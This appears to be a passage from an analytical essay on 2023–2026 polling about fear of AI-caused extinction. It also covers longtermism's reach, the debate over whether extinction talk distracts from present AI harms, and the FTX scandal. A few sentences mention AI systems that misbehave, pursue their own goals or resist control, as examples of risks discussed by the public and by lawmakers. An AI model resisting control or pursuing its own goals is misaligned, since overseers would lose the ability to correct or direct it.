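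### How the wording moves the figures

Far fewer people expect extinction than worry about it. In a poll for The Argument, an online magazine, 27% of voters considered it likely that AI would make humanity extinct (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The table lists this result with those from three other questions asked the same year.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
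|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% said yes |
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 45% very or somewhat |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
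| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |

Some of the spread could reflect a real change between spring and autumn, but the questions are also very different. People can easily agree that something could threaten our survival even if they think the threat is unlikely or that we would survive it, whereas calling extinction likely is a much stronger claim.

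"Concerned" is also ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might be very concerned because the outcome would be terrible, while someone who puts it at 20% might try not to think about it and answer "not very". YouGov let people answer that they were not sure, and 18% did. Excluding them raises the share who were concerned from 45% to 55%. In Quinnipiac's poll, 98% of people chose one of the four levels of concern, so differences in how undecided people were handled could explain about ten points of the 28-point gap between the two polls.

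Comparing answers to different poll questions can suggest very different trends. In August 2023, YouGov found that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, as the Miami radio station WIOD reported in *Poll* (2023). Worry seems unchanged over three years if we compare these figures with Quinnipiac's 73%, but it seems to have soared in six months if we compare Quinnipiac's figure with YouGov's 45% from April 2026. Only polls that repeat the same question can show which impression is closer to the truth.

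### The same question for three years

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will end the human race. It first asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023 (YouGov, 2023), then another 1,989 that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result for late 2024, YouGov (2025) gives the two for 2025, and YouGov (2026) gives the latest for the whole population.

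| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Major appeals since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | Pause letter; Yudkowsky's Time article |
| November 2023 | 43% | Extinction statement; Bletchley summit |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | Leike's resignation |
| March 2025 | 37% | |
| June 2025 | 43% | |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; superintelligence statement; Sharma's resignation |

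By this measure, Americans were no more worried in April 2026 than they had been three years earlier. The share who were worried had fallen from 46% to 36% and then recovered. The polls since late 2024 each covered about 1,100 people and have margins of error of about four points, so small differences between them mean little, but the ten-point fall is too large to put down to chance.

The changes in worry don't match the timing of the appeals. Worry fell in the year and a half after the extinction statement. Most of the recovery came in the spring of 2025, before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. In the nine months that included the book, the superintelligence statement and Sharma's resignation, the figure rose by only two points.

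This is evidence against a large and lasting effect from any of these appeals, but it has two weaknesses. The first poll came shortly after the pause letter, which may have raised the starting figure of 46%. The question also came third in the April 2023 survey but thirtieth in April 2026, after people had rated a long list of other worries about AI, which might have made them more anxious or tired.

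The overall figures can't show when the change among liberals happened. If liberals are about 30% of adults, a rise of 19 points among them adds fewer than six points to the total, and a small fall among moderates could hide that. One other survey is weak evidence that the political gap opened late. Travis M. collected data in October 2025 and reported on the website Clearer Thinking that people's politics had no statistically significant effect on their overall concern about AI. But that study measured concern about AI in general, so a gap over extinction could already have existed.

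### Worried, but about other things first

Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name it. Roughly 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI, which is about 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% named AI. The figures are rounded, so the exact gap is uncertain, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have had little effect on what voters wanted politicians to work on.

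One reason may be that people worry more about other effects of AI. In YouGov's poll of April 2026, 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% for deepfakes, 57% for declining human oversight and 45% for job replacement. Of the 15 other effects in the poll, the reinforcement of social biases worried people least, and 37% were still very concerned about it. Travis M. likewise found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest among 16 worries.

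In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction each concerned more Americans than AI did. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults that August to pick up to three likely causes, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. This is close to the opposite of Ord's ranking, which puts the existential risk from AI at a hundred times that from nuclear war. Any effort longtermists made to teach the public their priorities had not succeeded by then.

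### Rival explanations

AI has improved visibly, scientists and company heads have warned about its dangers, and AI systems have misbehaved. People fear for their jobs, and many grew up with films about murderous machines. Each of these could make someone worry about extinction without the influence of philosophers.

Fiction probably explains part of the initial level of concern. In April 2023, when ChatGPT was only four months old, nearly half of Americans were already concerned about AI ending the human race. Films had shown them how that might happen long before anyone published an open letter. But fiction doesn't seem to explain why worry fell in 2024, when the same films were still available, or why conservatives' views differ, since they have seen the films too.

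Workers' fears about their own jobs poorly match the changes in worry about extinction. The share concerned about AI costing them their job, hours or pay was 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026, while worry about extinction fell and rose again. Between August 2024 and June 2025, as fear of extinction was rising again, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry dropped from 48% to 31%. More general pessimism about the economy could still matter, since 64% of Americans in April 2026 expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs in the country.

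Visible progress in AI is a more plausible explanation for the rise in worry. YouGov found that the share of Americans who think computers are more intelligent than people had doubled since 2022. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. This makes the fear hard to attribute to ignorance, though worried people may simply read more about AI. The decline in worry during 2024 is harder to explain, because AI kept improving that year. Perhaps people got used to chatbots and became worried again only when AI began doing more on its own, but these polls can't test that.

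The warnings and incidents of 2026 are the hardest causes to separate from each other. The break-in at Hugging Face, the employees' letter, METR's report, Coxon's resignation and the company heads' statements all came within about ten weeks, so a poll taken in mid-September measures their combined effect, along with any earlier trend. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026), which used a survey from 22–28 June, shows that worry among young adults was already rising before any of these events.

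Two Quinnipiac polls suggest that the warnings had a limited effect on general attitudes. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. People could still have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about daily life.

Distrust of AI company leaders may also have weakened their warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in these leaders. About half of the people in Politico's poll thought the leaders sincerely believed their warnings that AI could kill everyone, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. That gave about a quarter of Americans a reason to ignore the warnings, though a distrusted speaker can still persuade people, especially if the warning seems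 to go against the speaker's interests.

None of these explanations accounts for the political split. Conservatives saw the same progress and incidents and could read the same warnings, yet they were as worried about extinction in September 2026 as in 2023. Trump has played down the danger, which may have reassured his supporters and made his opponents more suspicious. Familiarity with AI may also matter. YouGov (2026) found in March that 28% of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, compared with 18% of the very liberal, although more of the very liberal had tried it at least once. Either explanation would mean that the same news affected people differently depending on their politics.

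To separate the causes, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same question every week or two and record which events they had heard about. If worry jumped after Coxon's post only among people who had seen it, that would suggest the warning was the cause rather than general progress in AI. Almost no such data exist. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run surveys about AI are rare, and the two YouGov series it tracks, on automation and on whether robots will surpass human intelligence, appear only twice a year. That is too infrequent to separate the effect of a break-in in July from that of a resignation in September.

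### Who has heard of longtermism?

Longtermist philosophers could have persuaded many people directly only if many people had come across them. Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises philanthropic funders, tested this with about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025.

Asking people whether they have heard of something overstates awareness. In this survey, 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. They therefore asked people who said they understood effective altruism to explain it. Judged generously, 1–2% of adults knew what it was. The share was less than 1% under a strict standard that required a clear reference to one of its main ideas or figures.

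Recognition of longtermism was lower, at 5%, which was less than the share who said they had heard of the survey's invented term. Around 1–2% said they recognized MacAskill, and a similar share said so of Bostrom, about the same as for a made-up name. Open Philanthropy reached 4%, though some of those respondents were probably guessing too. By contrast, 62% had heard of OpenAI and 18% of Altman.

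Awareness of effective altruism had not grown much as AI became famous. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports Rethink Priorities' first national measurement, a survey of 6,130 people in April 2022. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* found that in October 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement, 16% claimed to know the term and about 3% passed basic checks of their familiarity with it, roughly in line with polling from May 2022.

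These numbers put a rough upper limit on how much of the public's fear of extinction could come from knowing about effective altruism. Even if everyone who really knew about the movement in early 2025 feared extinction, and only because of it, they would account for no more than two of the 43 percentage points that YouGov found in June. Awareness also explains the political split poorly, since it had become more even between the parties by early 2025, while worry was much more divided by party in September 2026 than in 2023.

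The ceiling applies to people who know the movement by name. Someone can hear on a podcast that trillions of people might live after us, be moved by it and never learn the word "longtermism". Journalists have also written much more about the philosophy since Coxon's resignation, so more people may know it now. But the direct effect would be large only if a great many people were absorbing the argument without its name, and people's reactions to the argument make that unlikely.

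### Testing the message

*Testing framings of EA and longtermism* covers three pilot studies in which Rethink Priorities measured how much people liked various causes and ideas. In one, the researchers randomly assigned about 2,100 American adults to see only names (such as "longtermism" or "global catastrophic risk reduction"), only descriptions, or both. The description of longtermism mentioned a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away".

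Descriptions made people warmer towards almost every idea except longtermism, which did poorly in all three groups. People picked it most often as their least favourite and least often as their favourite. Those who saw only the description didn't much like the idea either, which suggests that the name isn't the only problem.

Another study compared longtermism with AI safety directly. About 1,200 British adults rated names and descriptions on a scale from 1 to 7. AI safety scored 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95 and longtermism 4.75. An estimated 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. Longtermism also came last when participants were asked which topic they wanted to learn more about, while AI safety was close to the top.

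A score of 4.75 is above the neutral midpoint of 4, so the British public was lukewarm rather than hostile. Each participant in that study rated all the items, which encourages comparisons that people rarely make in ordinary life. The researchers called their results initial and warned against relying on them too heavily until larger studies had replicated them.

The remaining study tested blunter wording. About 1,400 Americans saw either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause, chosen at random. For pandemics, the moderate version was about strengthening health systems, while the other warned of diseases that could destroy humanity. People liked the two about equally, so talk of humanity's destruction doesn't necessarily put people off. This fits Nanda and Alexander's 2022 advice to talk about the danger and leave out the philosophy.

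However, all three studies measured liking, and a person can dislike a message and still be frightened by it. Schubert, Caviola and Faber came closer to testing the longtermist argument itself in their experiments on extinction. More people judged extinction to be uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that left some survivors, when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences or told them that humanity would otherwise have had a wonderful future. The argument can therefore change how bad people think extinction would be, at least while they are answering a questionnaire.

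That is not the same as making them worry about AI. A direct test would randomly assign people to read a longtermist case for AI safety, a case based on people alive today, or something irrelevant. Researchers would then ask all three groups how worried they were and what they would give up to reduce the danger, both immediately and a month later. None of these studies did that. Their results suggest that the present-focused case would be more popular, but they don't show which case would produce more lasting concern.

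### Influence through other people

National averages may miss the people through whom longtermism had most of its effect. Rethink Priorities found that people were more likely to know of effective altruism if they had more education, had higher incomes or were aged 25 to 45. Men were two to three times as likely as women to know of it, and graduates of several top-ranked universities were more likely to know of it than other people who had attended university. AI companies, think tanks and newspapers recruit heavily from these groups, so an idea known to 1% of the country could be familiar to a large share of the people who write open letters.

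The indirect effect depends on two steps. First, longtermist ideas or money led someone to give a warning they would not otherwise have given. Second, that warning worried the public. Polls can test the second step, but the 2026 surveys were too far apart to do it well. Testing the first step requires evidence about particular people, such as what they read, what grants they received, and what they did before and after. For Coxon, that evidence points to both Bostrom's book and the incidents of 2026.

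The September warnings may have caused half of the 19-point rise among liberals, though that is a generous assumption. Even then, longtermism could be responsible for anywhere from almost none to nearly all of that half, depending on whether people like Coxon and Amodei would have spoken up without it. Amodei's stated reasons for changing his mind would have alarmed someone who had never thought about the distant future. But longtermists had spent years helping to build the field in which he made his career.

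## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

If longtermists helped put AI extinction in the news, they may also have pushed other subjects out of it. Many people who study present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs, believe this happened. In May 2023, soon after Hinton began to speak publicly about the danger of extinction, Oxford Internet Institute professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) complained that science fiction was being "dressed up as science". They wrote that experts had warned about AI for years and that the harms had already arrived.

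The objection has four premises:

1. People and institutions have limited attention to give to AI.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of it.
3. Present harms would otherwise have received that attention.
4. AI companies gain, because a hypothetical catastrophe costs them less than rules about the products they sell now.

Talk of extinction could distract from present harms even if no company gained from the distraction. But the claim that companies do gain makes the objection much more persuasive, because it suggests that somebody powerful wants the distraction.

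### The critics' case

In June 2023, the month after the extinction statement, the journal *Nature* sided with the critics in an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argues that governments that picture AI as an all-powerful machine will race to own it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argues that talk of doomsday lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute in New York, told the journal that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

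The fullest version of this criticism comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions. In its 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp blame longtermism by name. They argue that once someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by all future generations, no violation of anyone's rights today can matter as much. They think this suits AI companies because superintelligence never threatens profits, since business continues if AI stays under control and profits no longer matter if it doesn't.

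Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously, accept that future people matter, and agree that research on present accountability and on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. But they object to a way of ranking problems in which "one framework is designed to override the other".

That is a fair description of strong longtermism. It fits the minimal version much less well, since Greaves and Tarsney thought that version might need under 2% of world output. The calculation may explain what some donors fund, but it can hardly explain the news coverage, since the letters and statements that made headlines didn't use it.

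The Brussels think tank CEPS was more worried about lawmakers. Its paper *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) accuses longtermists of preferring to discuss a hypothetical extinction rather than regulate the AI that hospitals, employers and public offices already use. Much of the argument, though, is that longtermists overlook climate change, pandemics and AI's power to help with both. The charge is weak on pandemics, which longtermist donors have spent heavily to prevent. CEPS also undercut its own worry about lawmakers by concluding that the alarm had not swayed the regulators. Von der Leyen had spoken of extinction, but the European Union's AI Act does not mention it.

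The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered the journal's editors in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while their engineers thought the real risk was about one in 100. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, roughly one in ten million, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone.

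He is right that calling a danger speculative isn't enough to dismiss it. But his principle covers when to take a risk seriously, not how many articles or hearings it should get. A critic could accept the principle and still think that extinction gets too much attention.

### Less attention than what?

Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles a year about the dangers of AI, 80 of them on present harms and 20 on extinction. After chatbots arrive, it publishes 200 a year on each. The share of articles about present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, but their number has more than doubled.

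The critics are right that extinction drew attention from present harms if the newspaper's 180 extra articles on extinction replaced articles on subjects such as biased hiring software. If the extra articles instead replaced coverage of an unrelated subject such as football, they took no attention from present harms, and may even have drawn more attention to them by making editors more interested in AI generally.

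The critics' argument therefore depends on a claim about what would have happened without talk of extinction, and that claim could be true of some groups and false of others. Voters can worry about both extinction and present harms, but editors, donors and legislatures have limited space, money and time to divide between them.

### The public

The best evidence about ordinary people comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

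Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across topics.

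Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on how capable AI was of causing each, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

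| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

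If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, by 0.42 in the second study, and that drop narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third study found a small rise instead. The only clear effect was an increase in the first study, where people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms. In every group of the third study, people also rated immediate harms as likelier than existential ones.

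Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that frightening people about extinction doesn't make them dismiss bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about whether it draws their attention away from those harms. The questionnaire asked about present harms, so participants couldn't overlook them. They also didn't have to choose between the dangers, because they could rate both highly. (Some of the studies also had people rank the risks, but the published test uses the ratings.) Participants answered immediately after reading five headlines once, and by 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction.

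Survey experiments cannot show which articles editors dropped or which bills committees never reached. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, likewise notes that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation. Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

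Searches are a closer measure of attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through two years of warnings about extinction and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on a present harm, suicides connected with chatbots.

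Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers are campaigners who fear extinction themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. They advise others who share the fear to talk about jobs and children, because public demand for regulation might also reduce the risk of extinction. The research predates Coxon's resignation, which may have changed what people search for.

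### Newspapers and donors

Extinction takes up less of the news than critics of extinction talk suggest. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 16,312 articles that described negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them. Societal risks, such as job losses and election manipulation, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, in 32.9%. Environmental harm appeared in only 1.9%, far less often than existential risks.

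An AI model sorted the articles and put about 15% of a hand-checked sample into clearly wrong categories. This makes the exact percentages doubtful, though errors of that size are unlikely to explain a ratio of seven to one. Most paywalled articles are also missing. More importantly, the figures combine nearly three years, so they can't show whether coverage of present harms fell after the appeals of spring 2023.

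The same three researchers compared American outlets by political leaning in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). When right-leaning outlets covered the safety of AI systems, they concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots that were unreliable or easy to misuse. Yet right-leaning outlets also covered discrimination and toxic content more often, in 36% of their articles compared with 25% for left-leaning outlets, so extinction had not crowded out discrimination. The discrimination they covered was often bias against conservatives, whereas left-leaning outlets covered cases such as mortgage software that rejects applicants of colour.

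To test the complaint that executives dominate the conversation, someone would have to count whom journalists quoted rather than which topics they covered, since an article about job losses can quote only company heads and one about extinction can quote their critics.

An analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023 compared attention and money before and after that spring. Its author worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. Searches for prominent critics and their organisations mostly held steady or rose. In a statistical model, interest in extinction had no clear effect on most of the searches, though it seemed to reduce those for copyright and increase those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The author acknowledged that the model left out other likely causes.

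Foundations kept funding work on AI's present harms after extinction became a prominent topic. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. However, foundations plan grants months ahead, and the analysis ended too soon to detect a slow decline.

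Groups that work on present harms may still have lost share of funding, because money for AI safety has grown so fast. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. But the foundation weighs AI safety against malaria, pandemics and farm animal welfare. If it had never considered extinction from AI, it would probably have given the money to one of those causes rather than to campaigners against biased software, so the people who lost attention may be children who need bednets.

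### What companies gain

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyse the distraction argument premise by premise. They identify four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction, and examine whether each one happened, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

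- **Hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear does.
- **Executives dominating policy debates.** They accept that executives are prominent, but trace this to money and power the companies already had. In other industries, such as tobacco, executives usually play dangers down.
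- **Companies steering discussion towards the future.** They find little evidence. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company's agreements deterred staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, which suggests a company trying to keep risks quiet.
- **Politicians writing laws about future AI.** In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks.

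They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, although they allow for some trade-offs. Their point about ChatGPT is convincing. Their point about OpenAI is weaker, because a company could speak freely about imaginary future machines while silencing complaints about the ones it has built, which is roughly what the critics suspect. The example of Newsom's veto is also out of date, since California enacted a law on the most advanced models a year later. They rely on the forum analysis for evidence that present harms kept their share of attention, so the two works don't independently confirm each other.

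Companies that build powerful models can also gain by calling fears about those models a distraction. Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among those who wanted attention on current problems instead of futuristic predictions. By November 2026, Amodei was using fears about powerful models to argue for a legal waiting period that would bind his own company. His argument is hard to reconcile with the prediction that talk of doomsday would weaken the case for regulation, though rules that bind every company may suit those already ahead.

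### What lawmakers wrote

The Bletchley summit is the critics' best example. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one with democracy, rights and fairness. Even the author of the forum analysis counted this as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers replied that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms. A few days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that covered bias, fraud and job losses alongside the dangers of advanced models. (President Trump later rescinded it.)

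According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 U.S. federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, bills, orders and agency guidance. An AI model recorded which risks each document mentioned and whether it set out detailed measures. The table shows some of the results, and one document can count towards several rows.

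| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

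Federal officials wrote about dangerous capabilities more often than about discrimination, which gives the critics some support. But a model can have dangerous capabilities without threatening extinction. The classic fear of a machine that pursues its own goals appears in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination.

Jobs and the environment get little coverage in Hung and colleagues' collection. Talk of extinction is unlikely to be the cause, since loss of control gets about as little. Hung and colleagues suggest that lawmakers find it hard to agree on questions about who gains and who loses. They also note that the collection leaves out general laws, so ordinary employment or environmental law may cover some of these harms. Like the newspaper study, theirs combines several years, so it can't show whether one subject displaced another.

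State legislatures have been busier, mostly with present harms. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 67 deepfake laws among the 144 AI laws enacted that year. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted another 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026. Companion chatbots were the most active subject, with 14 laws, many meant to protect children or prevent self-harm. Only California and New York had laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to assess critical risks, and Illinois legislators had just passed a third.

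Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination did lose ground. Brennen describes their "near total collapse", above all in Colorado, where legislators greatly narrowed their 2024 law after years of debate. In New York, by contrast, the Senate passed a similar bill in 2026, as the start-up advocacy group Engine notes in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

Federal pressure explains the decline better than the fear of extinction that was rising at the time. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws that they considered burdensome, but exempted child safety and data centre infrastructure. States then passed many laws on those subjects. The administration also opposed state rules on advanced models, so it was not favouring laws about extinction.

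Connecticut comes closest to a case where concern about extinction directly replaced concern about discrimination. After a broad bill on developers and users of AI failed in earlier sessions, legislators passed a narrower one covering chatbots, young people and developers of advanced models. But by Brennen's account, the part on advanced models only protected whistleblowers and did not require companies to assess risks or report incidents. So even if one concern did replace the other, the law did little about extinction risk.

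### Rules that serve both purposes

Some researchers deny that the two concerns have to compete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can worsen other threats to humanity's survival. Müller and Spielkamp describe one way this could happen, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against a catastrophe. They complain that longtermists neglect such chains of events because these are hard to model. On the other side of the debate, Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers in AI safety, argued in the Time article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on present problems could help to prevent extinction.

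Some remedies for present harms would do little about extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which might make a chatbot fairer but do nothing about a system that resists control. Independent audits are more promising, because an inspector with access to a company's models could look for both kinds of problem. In 2026 the Illinois legislature and the New York Senate both voted for such audits. The Illinois audits would cover the most advanced models, while New York's would cover systems that make high-risk decisions about people, so a company could pass either audit without being checked for the other kind of problem.

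## Scandal, criticism and political attack

Longtermist donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety, so the field's reputation came to depend partly on theirs. Sam Bankman-Fried, the most famous of those donors, lost his fortune in November 2022, and it emerged that he had defrauded customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. By 2026, the Trump administration was responding to warnings about AI by attacking effective altruism, and some people who feared AI themselves had begun to treat the movement as part of the danger.

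### The fall of FTX

MacAskill met Sam Bankman-Fried, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 2012 and encouraged him to "earn to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. Torres (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that Bankman-Fried became a trader, spent a year at MacAskill's Centre for Effective Altruism, and then went into cryptocurrency to get rich so that he could give to charity. His exchange, FTX, declared bankruptcy in November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

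FTX's bankruptcy ended the FTX Future Fund's grants for AI safety and embarrassed the longtermist philosophers. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Alice Crary points out that MacAskill had advised the fund, which committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another group he advised. Torres accuses leading effective altruists of spreading the myth that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, when he had a $35 million penthouse.

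OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, so the scandal damaged the movement's reputation just as the public was starting to think about AI. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes steady growth until 2022 and several difficult years afterwards. "We're on an up right now," said Zachary Robinson, who now runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. But two weeks later, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reported an uproar because Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, had hired Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm and was also convicted of fraud.

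Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk resembled the "fanaticism" that worried Greaves and MacAskill. In a 2022 interview, Cowen asked whether he would keep playing an imaginary double-or-nothing game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and Bankman-Fried was willing. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is about 0.1%.

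A person can reason like this without caring about the distant future, and nothing in the game excuses fraud. Greaves and MacAskill had limited their case for helping the far future to options that violate nobody's rights. Crary thinks such limits are flimsy. She argues that if a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs millions of deaths, the calculation seems to justify almost any means, and that longtermists who reject violence offer few safeguards against it. Bankman-Fried's crimes can't settle this disagreement, because many financiers have stolen from their customers for reasons unrelated to moral philosophy.

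### Torres and Gebru's critique

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru object to a much wider set of ideas. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven of them under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want technology to carry people beyond their biological limits, and extropians were early, very optimistic transhumanists. Singularitarians look forward to an intelligence explosion. Modern cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space.

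Torres and Gebru trace these ideas to twentieth-century eugenicists, including Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism". They think that people who dream of superior posthuman beings have inherited the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence. They also argue that these ideas drive the race to build AI that can do everything. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical device because they know what it is for, but nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose, so Torres and Gebru would rather have narrow systems built for particular tasks. In their view, people who fear superintelligence belong to the same camp as people who want to speed its arrival, since both expect it to bring either paradise or ruin, and both overlook the workers and minorities whom AI companies harm now.

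Some of the connections are real. In 2002 Bostrom counted a permanent failure to become posthuman as an existential disaster, and Yudkowsky at first tried to speed up the development of superhuman AI. Crary adds that prominent longtermists support biological enhancement, which reminds her of eugenics. She also cites a longtermist who argued that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more for humanity's future than saving lives in poor countries, because people in rich countries are more innovative and productive.

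But people with shared intellectual ancestors can disagree fundamentally about AI. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who promotes rapid AI development under the name Beff Jezos, wants to follow what he calls the "will of the universe" towards greater intelligence, while Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban. The acronym covers both men, so it doesn't help predict what either will do. Defenders of human enhancement also distinguish voluntary enhancement from the forced sterilization that made eugenics notorious. And Nanda's case for AI safety doesn't depend on any of the seven ideologies, because it requires only a fair chance that AI will kill people now alive.

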